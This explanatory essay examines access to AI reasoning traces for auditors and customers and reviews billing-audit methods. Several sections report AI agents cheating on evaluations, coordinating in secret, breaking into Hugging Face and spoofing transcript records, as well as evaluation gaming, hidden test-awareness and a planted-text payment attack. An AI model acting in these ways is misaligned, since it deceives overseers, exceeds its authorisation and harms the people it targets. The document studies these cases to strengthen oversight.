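A trace may contain material that the model withheld from its answer. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* found hazardous information in the hidden reasoning behind some answers that had properly refused a harmful request. Showing users those traces would have given them that information despite the refusals. Anthropic seems to mean this kind of misuse when it says that its summaries prevent misuse, though it doesn't specify the kind in its guide.

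This is a good reason to withhold the dangerous passages from the public, and from deployers whose products might display them, but not to withhold everything else. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic encrypted the passages about dangerous subjects and displayed the rest, so a booking agent's remarks about flexible fares would have stayed visible. This approach depends on a filter that detects dangerous material every time, and a provider may reasonably worry that it would miss some.

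Dangerous content in a model's reasoning is a reason to restrict who can read it, rather than to hide it from everyone. Some auditors would need to read even the dangerous passages, for instance to check whether the model's refusals are reliable. A provider would want to vet these auditors and control where they worked.

Hiding a trace can also make a leak of private information harder to notice. Anthropic warns that encrypted thinking blocks may contain private information that a person inspecting a transcript cannot see. Developers often publish logs of their work with AI agents. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* examined 315,320 reasoning blocks from public repositories and recovered 367 items of personal data and 182 credentials, such as passwords and the keys that give software access to an account. Some of the personal data had not appeared in anything the user typed.

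That is about one sensitive item for every 570 blocks. Most blocks would therefore have been harmless to publish, but a long agent session can produce hundreds of them, and one working password is enough to do damage. Some of the developers had tried to remove sensitive data before posting their logs, but they could clean only the part they could read.

Summaries help keep passwords and keys out of view, which Javaheri and colleagues accept even though they are otherwise sceptical of summaries. Providers could argue that a raw trace in plain text would expose more people than an encrypted one, since anyone who found a leaked log could read it immediately.

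Privacy is a good reason not to publish traces from real customers' conversations, but a much weaker reason to withhold a deployer's own traces from it. If the Lisbon customer typed in a passport number and the agent repeated it in its reasoning, the travel company already has that number in the conversation log. A readable trace would let the company find and delete the second copy. Zhang and colleagues note that traces can also reveal the confidential instructions a business has written for its agent, so the deployer might have good reason to keep the trace from its users.

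An auditor who reads customers' conversations has to protect the personal data in them. Access to the reasoning trace adds to that duty, particularly where the model has brought in information about someone who was not part of the conversation. The provider could first remove names and account numbers, as long as it marked each deletion so that the auditor didn't mistake an edited trace for a complete one.

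### Speed and ease of reading

When a provider leaves the reasoning field empty, the answer starts sooner only because the reasoning isn't sent first. The provider could also avoid that delay by storing the reasoning and letting the deployer fetch it later. Speed is therefore a reason to omit the reasoning by default, but not a reason to offer no setting that returns the raw text.

Length is a better reason to keep raw traces off the screen. The DeepSeek R1 traces in the hint experiment ran to several thousand tokens, and few people booking a flight would want to read that much. OpenAI listed "user experience" among its reasons for hiding o1's reasoning. Claude's progress notes also spare users from reading long traces.

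A deployer can handle the problems of speed and length by keeping the trace on its own systems and showing users something shorter. These problems matter little to an auditor, who reads the trace after the event and expects it to be long.

Providers may also present a consequence of secrecy as a convenience. OpenAI promoted its Responses API, which can keep hidden reasoning on the company's servers between requests, as faster, more flexible and easier to use. The software developer Sean Goedecke called this "a bit underhanded" because he saw the service as a way around a difficulty that OpenAI had created by hiding the traces. He did not object to the secrecy but wanted OpenAI to be open about the reason for it. Goedecke inferred OpenAI's motive, and the service could be both convenient and a workaround.

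### The commercial interest

OpenAI listed "competitive advantage" among the factors in its decision to hide o1's reasoning traces, along with user experience and the option of monitoring the traces. It didn't say how much weight each had. A company in its position would have wanted to keep the traces from rivals even if publishing them posed no danger to anyone, so the decision is little evidence of how seriously OpenAI took the other two factors.

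The companies' complaints about distillation also serve their political interests. Anthropic argues in its post that the distillation campaigns strengthen the case for American export controls on advanced chips, which would hold back the same Chinese competitors. Anthropic therefore had more than one reason to publish its evidence, though the evidence may still be sound, and the federal advisory suggests that much of it is.

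Google Threat Intelligence Group says that distillation does not usually threaten ordinary users and that the risk falls mainly on companies that develop models and sell access to them. Those companies get most of the protection from hidden traces. The travel company and its customer lose the evidence about the fare and get little in return, apart from whatever safety benefit comes from slowing the spread of copied models that lack safeguards.

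*Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* (2025), a Social Science Research Council post, argued that competitive pressure should not override the public's need for disclosure. It proposed different levels of access for businesses, researchers and regulators, and did not ask companies to publish everything.

Anthropic has already let an outside reader see commercially sensitive text that it withheld from the public. The public version of its *2025 Pilot Risk Report* (2025) left out some text that could help people misuse AI or was commercially sensitive. Anthropic showed all of the missing text to METR and to an internal review team, and asked both whether the deletions were appropriate. The material was a written report rather than raw traces, but some of the reasons for withholding it from the public also apply to raw traces.

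## What outside auditors can establish with and without the reasoning

How much an outside auditor loses without the reasoning depends on what they are trying to find out. *Loss of Oversight*, a May 2026 UK AISI report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, divides oversight into auditing a model before release, monitoring it in use, and investigating incidents afterwards.

### Testing, monitoring and investigation

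Taylor and colleagues drew on interviews with 25 experts from leading AI companies, government, non-profit groups and universities, a review of published research, and their own analysis. They identified more than twenty ways current oversight could get worse, and rated how likely and how serious each one was. A rating of "likely" means a 55–75% chance that the problem becomes as serious as stated before AI fully automates AI research. Because the ratings are judgements, they are better evidence of what well-informed people expected in May 2026 than of how fast oversight was changing. In December, AISI measured models getting harder to monitor, which is consistent with those expectations.

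The growing threat to pre-release testing is evaluation gaming, in which a model recognises a test and behaves differently because of it. An auditor who sees only good behaviour cannot tell whether it would continue outside the test. A raw trace may show that the model thinks it is being tested, which at least gives the auditor a reason to discount the result. The experts disagreed about how much to trust honeypots, staged situations meant to bring out a model's bad behaviour.

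AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* treats the reasoning trace as the most informative signal now available for monitoring models in use. Watching only a model's actions provides a minimum level of oversight, and works when the harm is obvious. A command that deletes a company's backups would stand out, but a payment to the wrong account looks like any other payment. According to the report, experts disagreed about whether action monitoring would prevent harm if a company could block or undo suspicious actions.

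Providers can read both their agents' reasoning and their actions. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI began to examine its agents' reasoning and tool use much more closely after they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Outsiders do little live monitoring of their own, but they can test the provider's monitors. METR reported in March 2026 that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring. In October it reported a similar three-week test at OpenAI, run with an employee of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Both tests found new weaknesses.

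Taylor and colleagues advise developers to keep logs good enough for investigators to reproduce worrying behaviour as well as examine it. Current systems store their memories and exchange messages in text, which an investigator can read later. Future systems might store memories as numbers, or keep changing their own parameters between sessions, in which case the model that caused an incident might no longer exist when someone investigates. In a post about the report, Taylor lists incident response, logging and reproducibility among neglected research areas.

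Taylor personally thinks oversight of today's models is "pretty decent". AISI says existing techniques largely work well for now, though neither expects this to last without new effort.

### A ladder of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known argument for giving auditors more than a model's outputs. An auditor with black-box access can only send the model inputs and read its outputs. No one can try every input, so the auditor mainly finds failures that someone thought to look for. White-box access, which covers the model's parameters and internal computations, lets the auditor search systematically for inputs that cause failures, or retrain a copy to bring out abilities that ordinary prompts miss. Information about the training data, the company's methods and its own test results helps the auditor decide what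 to test. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to state what access they had, because finding no problems is weaker evidence when that access was limited.

"Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits" appeared in January 2024, before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, and hidden reasoning doesn't fit neatly into the paper's categories of access. A raw reasoning trace is an output that customers cannot read, but a provider can show it to an auditor without handing over the model's parameters, so this carries less risk of model theft than white-box access.

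Nine months later, *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argued that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit. Such access gives the auditor evidence about the actual system, where documents only describe it. It also lets the auditor choose new tests and works on any kind of model. The paper calls the results "guaranteed to be faithful" to how the system would behave in practice. That claim is less credible now, since recent models often infer that they may be in a test and may behave differently as a result. The two papers are otherwise compatible, because access to outputs can be necessary for an audit but not sufficient.

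The table compares five levels of auditor access to an agent that pays a firm's suppliers. The firm requires a person to approve any payment to a newly added account.

| What the auditor can see | A claim the auditor can check | A claim the auditor cannot check |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | The agent names the right account for 490 of 500 test invoices | It would do as well if it did not suspect a test |
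| Outputs with reasoning summaries | The reason shown to the firm is consistent with the agent's answer | The agent never noticed that an account was new |
| Raw traces | The agent wrote that the account was new | It then asked for approval, as it wrote that it would |
| Raw traces with full action logs | The agent wrote that the account was new, then paid without asking for approval | Nothing missing from the trace influenced the payment |
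| The model's internals as well | Suppressing an internal signal linked to being tested changes how often the agent breaks the rule | The agent would never break the rule in a situation nobody has tried |

A deployer usually has the action log but not the raw reasoning trace, and for many claims the log is the more useful of the two. For example, to check that no payment above $10,000 went out without approval, an auditor needs complete payment and approval records, and the agent's reasoning adds nothing.

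The top level is also less useful in practice than it may sound. Taylor notes that some companies have begun to use simple probes in their products to detect particular patterns in a model's internal activity. More advanced methods remain experimental, so an auditor with full access to a model's internals would still get much of their information from the text.

### A payment to the wrong account

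Suppose the firm tells this agent to pay a printer's $4,800 invoice by the end of the day. An account counts as new for 30 days. The supplier file lists two accounts for the printer. The firm has used one, ending in 4471, for three years. A clerk added the other, ending in 9035, six days ago after an email about a change of bank, and the email turns out to be a fraud. The action log has four entries:

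```
10:02  Opened invoice
10:03  Read supplier file
10:04  Opened printer's web page
10:06  Paid $4,800 to account ending 9035
```

The log is accurate but fits at least three explanations. The agent may have misread the rule and assumed that any account in the supplier file already had approval. The web page may have contained planted text telling payment agents that the new account was approved. Or the agent may have known that it needed approval and paid anyway because the invoice was due.

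*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) sorts the causes of such incidents into cognitive factors, such as misunderstanding a request; contextual factors, such as planted instructions; and system-related factors, such as the training data. The first two explanations are cognitive and contextual, respectively. A knowing breach might have a system-related cause, for example if training had rewarded finishing tasks more than obeying rules. To tell these factors apart, the paper recommends obtaining activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about the agent's tools. It also notes that existing incident reports rely largely on public data, which excludes the agent's reasoning and browsing history.

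An auditor can check for planted text without the reasoning trace if the firm's software saved the page as the agent received it. If the saved page is complete and contains no such text, the auditor can rule out planted text as the explanation. If the log kept only the web address, the auditor would have to visit the page, and whoever planted the text may have removed it by then.

The raw trace could narrow down the remaining possibilities, though each likely passage would leave some doubt.

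| What the trace contains | What it supports | What remains in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| "It's in the supplier file, so it must be approved" | A misreading | Whether planted text prompted the idea without a mention |
| "The printer's page says this account is approved" | Planted text | Whether the agent would have paid without the page |
| "This needs approval, but the invoice is due today" | A knowing breach | Whether the deadline was the real reason |
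| No mention of approval | None of the three in particular | Whether the agent overlooked the rule or left it out of the trace |

The third passage would be the most valuable, because no other record could easily replace it. Auditors can establish from the payment records that the agent broke the rule, but not that the rule came up in its reasoning just beforehand.

Rerunning the task could be better evidence than the trace of whether planted text caused a payment. Suppose the auditor runs the task 100 times with the text on the page and 100 times without it, and the agent pays the wrong account 40 times with the text and twice without it. About 38 of the 40 wrong payments, or 95%, would then be due to the text, making it the probable cause of the original payment even if the trace never mentions the page. The estimate depends on using the same model, instructions and files, and on the agent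 behaving in the reruns as it did in real use.

The firm can fix part of the problem without establishing the cause. If its payment software blocked payments to any new account until a person had approved the account, the same payment would fail under all three explanations. The cause still matters to others, because planted text would put every customer of the printer at risk, and a model that knowingly ignores approval rules could do so for any firm that uses it.

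### What evaluators received and what they found

METR has had more access to raw traces than any other outside body whose work is on public record. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluations by METR between March 2023 and September 2026. METR carried out 12 of them in partnership with the developers. The other three had no company involvement and covered open-weight models from DeepSeek or Alibaba's Qwen family. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, but it does accept access to the models and free use of them.

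METR's evaluation of GPT-5 in August 2025 is an early example of a model's reasoning affecting an auditor's conclusion. A low score on a test of dangerous abilities can mean that a model lacks the ability or that it is deliberately holding back, and the answers alone may look the same. METR had an AI system review GPT-5's reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the review helped METR judge that GPT-5 was unlikely to be holding back and detected many cases of cheating. OpenAI's answers to a checklist of questions also made METR more confident that the results were not misleading.

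Readers of the published evaluation saw less than METR did. According to Sato, who works at METR, the redactions covered details of the checklist, some longer extracts from the reasoning, and some context about an interim report. Sato said none of them affected the conclusions, but readers have to trust METR on that, much as METR trusts OpenAI on some of the checklist.

The terms have since stayed much the same. METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025 under a non-disclosure agreement that required OpenAI's communications and legal staff to approve the published post. The same conditions applied in June 2026, when METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol. For that evaluation, OpenAI provided the raw reasoning, a version of the model without its usual safeguards, and updated answers to an earlier questionnaire.

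METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is the length of software task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours if it excluded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures a robust measurement.

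An evaluator who missed the cheating could therefore have overstated the result more than twentyfold. METR does not report how much the raw reasoning helped it catch the cheating. Some of the cheating would have been visible in the model's actions, so the evaluation supports examining complete runs more strongly than it supports examining reasoning traces in particular.

METR found it reassuring that the misbehaviour was easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. It added that a future model with far fewer visible faults could be more worrying, because the model might have learned to hide them. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes a possible early example. Apollo Research, another safety group with early access, found that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote about being tested far less than GPT-5.5 had. The model might have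 recognised fewer tests, or recognised them without writing it down. METR says that no ordinary evaluation before release can rule out this sort of hiding, and that doing so takes deep access to the company's internal systems.

In an early 2026 exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR received non-public information about how staff used the companies' internal models. METR's *Progress Report March* (2026) says that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without any human knowing. Outsiders testing only the public products could not have reached that conclusion, because it concerns models and working practices they never see.

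Government access has also varied by model. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* quotes the raw reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. But AISI did not have full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, so it had to leave them out of its analysis of how models reason about cheating.

AISI lacked full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, but its results from models whose reasoning it could read give some idea of what it missed. Every model it tested sometimes tried to cheat, and many attempts came with no reasoning about the cheating. Claude Opus 4.7 rarely wrote any reasoning for the action in question, because it decides for itself when to reason. In other cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead. Full access to GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 could have revealed that kind of evidence, though it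 would often have turned up nothing. Asking the models afterwards was no substitute, since they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems on 28 July 2026. Agents in a cyber test had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The transfers were the first sign of this, and AISI could see them in network traffic without reading anything the agents had written.

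### Inside the Hugging Face investigation

The fullest outside examination of raw reasoning so far followed the Hugging Face break-in. Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research describe six days of work at OpenAI's offices, over three visits, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts with raw reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents exchanged. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers and used about $400,000 worth of free computing.

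OpenAI had given the agents hacking exercises that required them to retrieve a hidden code, and some were impossible. The agents were supposed to work separately, but around 1,200 of them found a way to communicate through a shared software store. Within hours they worked out how to calculate the codes. They held back because they wrongly believed that a scoring program would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had not followed the intended method. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face.

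The investigators concluded that the agents broke in mainly to learn how the scoring program worked, and less to steal answers. A log of the break-in alone would show stolen credentials and downloaded private datasets, which are at least as consistent with simple answer theft. The reasoning also showed that agents recognised the attack as outside their task and joined in anyway. The agents discussed many of their plans in messages to one another, so the raw reasoning traces were not the only evidence of motive.

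The traces also helped investigators interpret false entries in the action records. Some agents learned to make a transcript show one command while the computer ran another. In one case, the recorded command should have returned "REAL", but the transcript shows "SPOOFTEST". The agent's reasoning after that step makes clear that it was testing the trick. Wijk and colleagues found false entries in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. All were small, obvious tests, but the investigators could not rule out having missed subtler ones. The agents did not tamper with their reasoning, perhaps because OpenAI avoids training on it.

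Wijk and colleagues checked how complete their transcripts were by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the action that had sent each one. They estimated that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. Their first set had contained only about 285 transcripts. After they described its limits, OpenAI supplied a broader set, and they substantially revised their account.

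The investigators had the traces, but many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to search and summarise them. About 5% of the attacking agents had run on that same model. GPT-5.6 Sol made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. In one case an agent had submitted malicious code under a harmless description, and the summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had deliberately misled them. An auditor who relies on another model's summary of the reasoning faces some of the same risks as a customer who receives a summary from the provider, but the auditor can go back to the original.

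They also could not run experiments, such as the reruns in the payment example, on the internal model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had shut it down and blocked access to it.

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions in advance. These did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security breach went, or how training had produced the behaviour. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report and allowed at most 30 verbatim extracts from the reasoning. The private version contained more than 100, and the investigators paraphrased some of those they could not quote. OpenAI's own report on the incident contained almost no verbatim reasoning, according to the commentary *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*.

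### Dependence on the provider's goodwill

The company could have refused access in each of these cases. METR stated in its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion that depended on non-public information, and that the public should not treat the work as "robust formal oversight". METR said that in practice OpenAI checked only for confidential material, and that METR changed none of its conclusions as a result.

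The wish to keep companies' goodwill can influence a report even when the companies have no formal veto. Wijk and colleagues knew that a harsh account might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and they acknowledge that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, though they stand by their findings. The disclosure helps readers judge the report, but nobody outside can tell which sentences would have been different without this concern.

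A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* praised the investigators but criticized OpenAI for taking credit for an independent investigation that it allowed only on very restrictive terms. The commenter wanted investigators to have access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, and suggested requiring it by law if companies did not offer it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* says, more mildly, that METR's review was never meant to find the root cause. It also reports that a group of state attorneys general instructed OpenAI to preserve its records. METR can request records but has no power to stop a company from deleting them.

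Companies have their own reasons to be cautious about sharing raw reasoning traces with outside auditors. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) sets out six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know which company's unreleased model they are testing, and they refer to it by a code name. Even so, METR disclosed two security incidents in August 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models. METR believes neither incident exposed sensitive information, but a provider would want to know about both before letting raw traces leave its premises.

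Auditors also depend on employees who are willing to talk, and a dispute at OpenAI has made that willingness less certain. On 9 October 2026 the company said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, the 2025 paper that made much of the case for reading traces, lists Korbak and Balesni as its first two authors.

ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides' accounts of the dismissals. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three researchers violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no further details. Korbak said that talking to METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident, was his job,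 and that the company told him it fired him for how he had communicated with the group.

Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three researchers said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In the letter, they also warned that the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety, and urged the company to keep its promise to let in outside safety monitors.

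OpenAI has not said publicly what information the researchers mishandled, so outsiders cannot tell whose account is right. Both could be partly true, since someone can break a confidentiality rule while trying to help an auditor. Either way, employees now have reason to be careful about what they tell METR. The Hugging Face investigators needed OpenAI's researchers to explain how the company had selected the transcripts. An auditor who doesn't know how a company chose its records may not know what else to ask for. OpenAI's cooperation with METR did not visibly stop. METR published the results of its test of OpenAI's monitoring system on 22 October, 13 days after the company confirmed the dismissals, though much of that work may have preceded the dismissals.

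## What customers can check, and how visible reasoning affects trust

Ordinary customers cannot negotiate access to raw reasoning traces as METR does. They do learn how long the hidden reasoning is, because they pay for it by the token.

### The bill for hidden reasoning

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, a page of specifications and prices, lists Claude Opus 5.5 at $20 per million output tokens. Suppose the travel company's booking agent runs on Opus 5.5 and, for one request, writes 12,000 tokens of hidden reasoning and a 500-token reply. At that price, the 12,500 tokens cost $0.25. The company can count the tokens in the reply, which account for $0.01, but it has only Anthropic's count for the other $0.24.

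If the count of hidden tokens were 10% too high, the company would pay for 1,200 tokens that the model never wrote. That is $0.024, too little to notice on one request. Over a million such requests, it would add $24,000 to a correct bill of $250,000.

This example shows a gap in what customers can check, but it is not evidence that Anthropic or any other provider overcharges. The studies below tested simulated overcharging, not real bills. The blog post *measuring tokens* likewise recommends that developers measure token use themselves so that they can audit it, not because they suspect fraud. An honest mistake in a provider's counting software would be as hard for a customer to find as deliberate overcharging.

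The proportions in the example are realistic. In *Codex, I miss the reasoning summaries*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer posted the token counts for a coin-weighing puzzle. GPT-5.6 Luna used 3,305 output tokens, and 2,588 of them (78%) were reasoning.

Besides wrong counts, the position paper *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* warns of "quality downgrade", in which the provider bills for one service but delivers a cheaper one, for instance by switching to a smaller model.

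A customer can at least record the reported number of reasoning tokens for every request and compare it across similar tasks. If the booking agent's average rose from 12,000 to 20,000 tokens in a week, the travel company would have a reason to ask why. But the rise could come from harder requests, a new model version or a counting error, and the company could not tell which from the count alone.

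Researchers have proposed three ways to check the count of hidden reasoning tokens without showing the customer the trace. None of them tests whether the reasoning was sound. In the Lisbon case, an accurate count would include the tokens the agent used to reason about the word "flexible", but it would not explain why the customer got the wrong ticket.

### Estimating the length from the answer

Long, difficult problems usually take more reasoning than short, easy ones. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes PALACE, a system that uses this pattern to predict how many reasoning tokens a request should have needed. The customer supplies the prompt, the answer and the model settings. The auditor trains a small language model on a sample of prompts, reasoning traces and answers from the provider's model, which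 the provider has to release.

The auditor first trains this model on general questions and then makes specialised versions for subjects such as mathematics, programming and medicine. During the specialised training, each prediction earns a reward:

**R = max(0, 1 − |ŷ − y| / y)**

Here ŷ is the predicted number of tokens and y is the true number. A prediction of 9,000 for a 12,000-token trace scores 0.75, and a prediction of 24,000 or more scores 0. When a customer submits a request for checking, a separate program identifies the request's subject and selects the matching version. PALACE then compares the prediction with the billed count and flags the bill if the difference is too large.

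Wang and colleagues counted a prediction of a reasoning trace's length as correct if it was within 33% of the true length. Their best auditing models were right about 87% to 88% of the time on general questions, but only 58% to 64% of the time on mathematics, programming and medicine. For a 12,000-token trace, any prediction from about 8,000 to 16,000 tokens would count as correct, which is too wide a margin to detect a 10% overcount on one request.

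Adding up many requests cancels only some of the errors. For the same models, the predicted total for a whole set of questions was still off by roughly 5% to 17%. PALACE might therefore catch a provider that doubled its counts, but it could not reliably detect the 10% overcount in the billing example, even over a million requests.

All the training and test data came from DeepSeek's R1 and a smaller model distilled from it. An auditor would need new samples for each commercial model, since models differ in how much they write. The auditor would also have to trust the provider to supply typical samples, because samples with unusually long reasoning would make inflated bills look normal.

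### Counting fingerprints of the hidden text

*CoIn* (Sun, Wang et al., 2025) proposes checking the hidden tokens themselves, in coded form. The provider divides the trace into blocks and uses a program chosen by the auditor to convert every token and every block into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then hashes each embedding into a short fingerprint and repeatedly combines the fingerprints in pairs until one remains. Once the provider has given this final fingerprint to the auditor, it cannot change or add a token without producing a different one.

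If the customer questions the bill, the auditor requests the embeddings for a random sample of tokens, along with the neighbouring fingerprints needed to recalculate the final one. A match shows that the sampled tokens belonged to the original set. With blocks of 256 tokens, the 12,000-token trace in the billing example would have 47 blocks. By default, the first round would check 26 tokens in each of about 14 blocks, or 3% of the trace.

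A provider could still pad the trace with worthless text before making the fingerprints. CoIn therefore uses two small classifiers. One scores how well the sampled tokens fit their block, and the other scores how relevant the block is to the answer. If the scores are too low, the auditor samples more blocks. If the trace never passes, the auditor flags the bill, and the customer can ask the provider to justify it by disclosing the original reasoning.

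CoIn detected up to 94.7% of padded traces when the padding was three times as long as the genuine reasoning. When padding made up only 10% of the trace, it detected 40.1%. A flag would not prove that the provider had cheated, because the relevance classifier also rejected about 12% of genuine samples. Genuine reasoning includes digressions and dead ends that can look like padding.

CoIn works only if the provider cooperates and reveals some information about the reasoning. When Sun and colleagues tried to reconstruct blocks from the exposed embeddings and tokens, they recovered much of the meaning but little of the wording. Researchers have found in other experiments that reconstructed reasoning can be useful for distillation, so a provider might object to frequent audits.

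*Token Inflation* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested three auditing methods, including PALACE and CoIn, and found that a dishonest provider could pass all three because each relies on evidence the provider controls.

### Proving a random sample of the work

The third approach requires the provider to prove that it ran the right model and counted its tokens correctly. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) uses verifiable computation, a family of techniques for showing that a program ran correctly without revealing its private data. Proving every request would take far too much computation, so the system proves only a random sample.

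The provider first publishes a fingerprint of its reference model. For each request, it records the scores from which the model chose each token and sends the customer a fingerprint of those scores with the answer. The auditor poses as an ordinary customer, then reveals its identity and demands a proof only after receiving an answer. The proof must show that the recorded scores lead to the chosen tokens, and that those tokens lead to the answer and the billed token count. It also measures how far the scores differ from those of the reference model.

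Some difference is normal because computers round numbers slightly differently from run to run. In tests with Llama 3 70B, the difference exceeded 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, at 0.017% of steps in honest runs and at 11% of steps when the researchers secretly substituted a much smaller model.

The auditor needs only a sample because a provider would have to cheat often to gain much. Let α be the share of requests on which the provider cheats, d the chance that an audit of one such request exposes the cheating, and η the chance of missing it altogether that the auditor will accept. The number of audits needed is:

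**N = ln η / ln(1 − αd)**

A provider might cheat on 10% of requests, and auditing one of those requests might have a 1% chance of exposing the cheating. An auditor would then need to check about 3,000 requests to have a 95% chance of catching the provider, regardless of the size of the service.

Recording the scores slowed the service by 1% or less. In a prototype that ran the proofs in a secure enclave, a protected area of a processor, each proof took 400 to 900 times as long as the original request. At that rate, 3,000 proofs would take as long as 1.2 to 2.7 million ordinary requests, which is a small burden for a service that handles billions a day.

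IMMACULATE comes closest to checking the bill against the computation, but Guo and colleagues did not test it on inflated token counts. They argue mathematically that adding false tokens is equivalent to running a different model, but their experiments covered only model substitution and less precise arithmetic. The method also cannot settle a dispute over a particular bill, because the audit covers only the auditor's own requests. A provider that overcharged a handful of large customers could therefore go undetected. No customer can use the method until a provider agrees to record the scores and produce the proofs.

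#### Bills for agents

An agent may call a model many times for one booking, sometimes through a broker, a company that passes requests on to several providers. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) points out that a broker could charge twice for one genuine call and leave another off the bill. Each receipt would be valid and the total would add up, so checking the receipts one at a time would not reveal the error.

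The TokenProv prototype has companies sign a receipt each time a call passes between them. An auditor matches every call that a provider accepted to exactly one receipt. A signature alone proves only what the provider reported, so TokenProv adds a hardware-based or cryptographic proof that the count belongs to the actual run. In tests, it rejected all 1,600 attempted deceptions, and with signed receipts it ran at 94% to 107% of normal speed. But an auditor can match only the calls that appear in the records it receives, so someone has to keep the broker's records separately from its bill.

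### Whether visible reasoning improves people's judgement

An exact bill would not help the Lisbon customer decide whether to believe the agent. Seeing the agent's reasoning might help, but only if it made people better at telling right answers from wrong ones. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) explains that studies of automation separate trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a decision to act on advice. Whether reliance is appropriate depends partly on whether the advice is accurate, so a rise in trust is not a benefit in itself.

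Showing a chatbot's apparent reasoning can raise users' trust even when its advice is generated in the same way. In *Watching AI Think* (Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed a habit or a difficult feeling with a chatbot, and some saw a "thinking" panel for five seconds before the reply. The panel showed a statement of intent, such as a promise to use evidence-based strategies, rather than a real reasoning trace. Every group received advice generated in the same way, yet participants saw the chatbot with expert-sounding thoughts as trustworthy and competent, and described the one that showed no thinking as less warm and unengaging. The study measured participants' impressions and did not test whether they made better decisions.

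#### Raw traces, summaries and bare answers

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, made the most direct comparison of raw traces, summaries and answers alone. They gave high-school graduates eight difficult mathematics, physics and chemistry problems each from an Indian engineering entrance exam. DeepSeek R1 had answered four correctly and four incorrectly. Participants judged whether each answer was right and earned a bonus for every correct judgement.

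Each person saw one of five versions: the answer alone, the answer with R1's raw trace, the answer with a summary of the trace, or the answer with one of two explanations that another model wrote afterwards. One explanation argued only for the answer, while the other argued for and against it. Twenty-five people saw each version.

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference |
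|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
| Raw trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |

In the study by Palod and colleagues, showing people the raw trace raised their acceptance of right answers by almost 15 points compared with showing the answer alone, and left their acceptance of wrong answers unchanged. This result is more favorable to raw traces than the paper's conclusion that they persuade people to accept answers whether or not they are correct. The one-sided argument fits that conclusion better, since it raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers.

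But each percentage comes from only about 100 judgements, and the main text gives no significance tests, so several of these differences could be due to chance. Even if the improvement is real, it would leave a customer poorly protected, because people who read the raw trace still accepted more than half of the wrong answers.

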